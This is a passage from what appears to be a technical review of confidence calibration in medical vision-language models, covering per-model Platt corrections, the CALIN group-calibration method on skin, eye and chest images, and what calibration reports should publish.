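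The same thing happens with models instead of datasets. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues fitted a separate Platt correction for each VLM, using 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions in all, the combined share of answers that BICR could hand off rose from 6.8% to 15.0%. The corrections put the five models' scores on a common scale but did not improve the ranking within any model.

Separate corrections have practical drawbacks. Each correction needs its own labels, someone has to identify the kind of question before applying one, and a new kind of question has no correction yet. Shen, Szeto and colleagues had very few labels when they corrected GPT-4o-mini's confidence for different groups of patients in *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*. The model classified medical images after seeing only four labelled examples.

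Their method, CALIN, asks the model for a diagnosis without showing it an image. It assumes that the model should then have no preference between the possible answers, and corrects for any preference it finds. It does this once for all patients and once for each group, such as older or younger patients. If a group's correction is very different from the general one, CALIN moves it closer to the general one. On HAM10000, a set of skin images, the results were:

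| Correction | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Difference in calibration error between age groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| General only | 74.3 | 22.6 | 29.8 |
| Group only | 64.9 | 14.1 | 22.7 |
| Both | 74.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

Group corrections alone lowered ECE but also reduced accuracy by ten points, because changing the scores can change the model's answer. The combination avoided this accuracy loss and was far better calibrated. ECE also fell on the other two datasets, from 19.1% to 6.0% for eye images and from 28.1% to 17.1% for chest X-rays.

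CALIN's assumption is questionable because a disease may be more common in older patients, and a sensible guess without an image would reflect that. But pulling uncertain group corrections towards a shared one could also help with datasets that have few labels.

### What a report should contain

The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row per answer, giving the dataset, question, model, confidence method, score and whether the answer was correct. For VLCB this would be about 1.2 million rows, which is small enough to share easily. Readers could then compute any of the summaries above. If the researchers can't release such a file, these figures would do most of the same work:

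- for each dataset, model and method: the number of questions, accuracy, Brier score and AUROC
- for each confidence bin on each dataset: its edges, the number of answers, their mean confidence and their accuracy
- the AUROC for each pairing of correct answers from one dataset with incorrect answers from another
- the share of answers accepted and the error rate among them, for each dataset at several thresholds

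In either case, the report should also state:

- which datasets each average includes, their weights and any overlap between them
- how the researchers treated refusals and missing scores
- which data they used to fit any correction or threshold, and whether each dataset had its own
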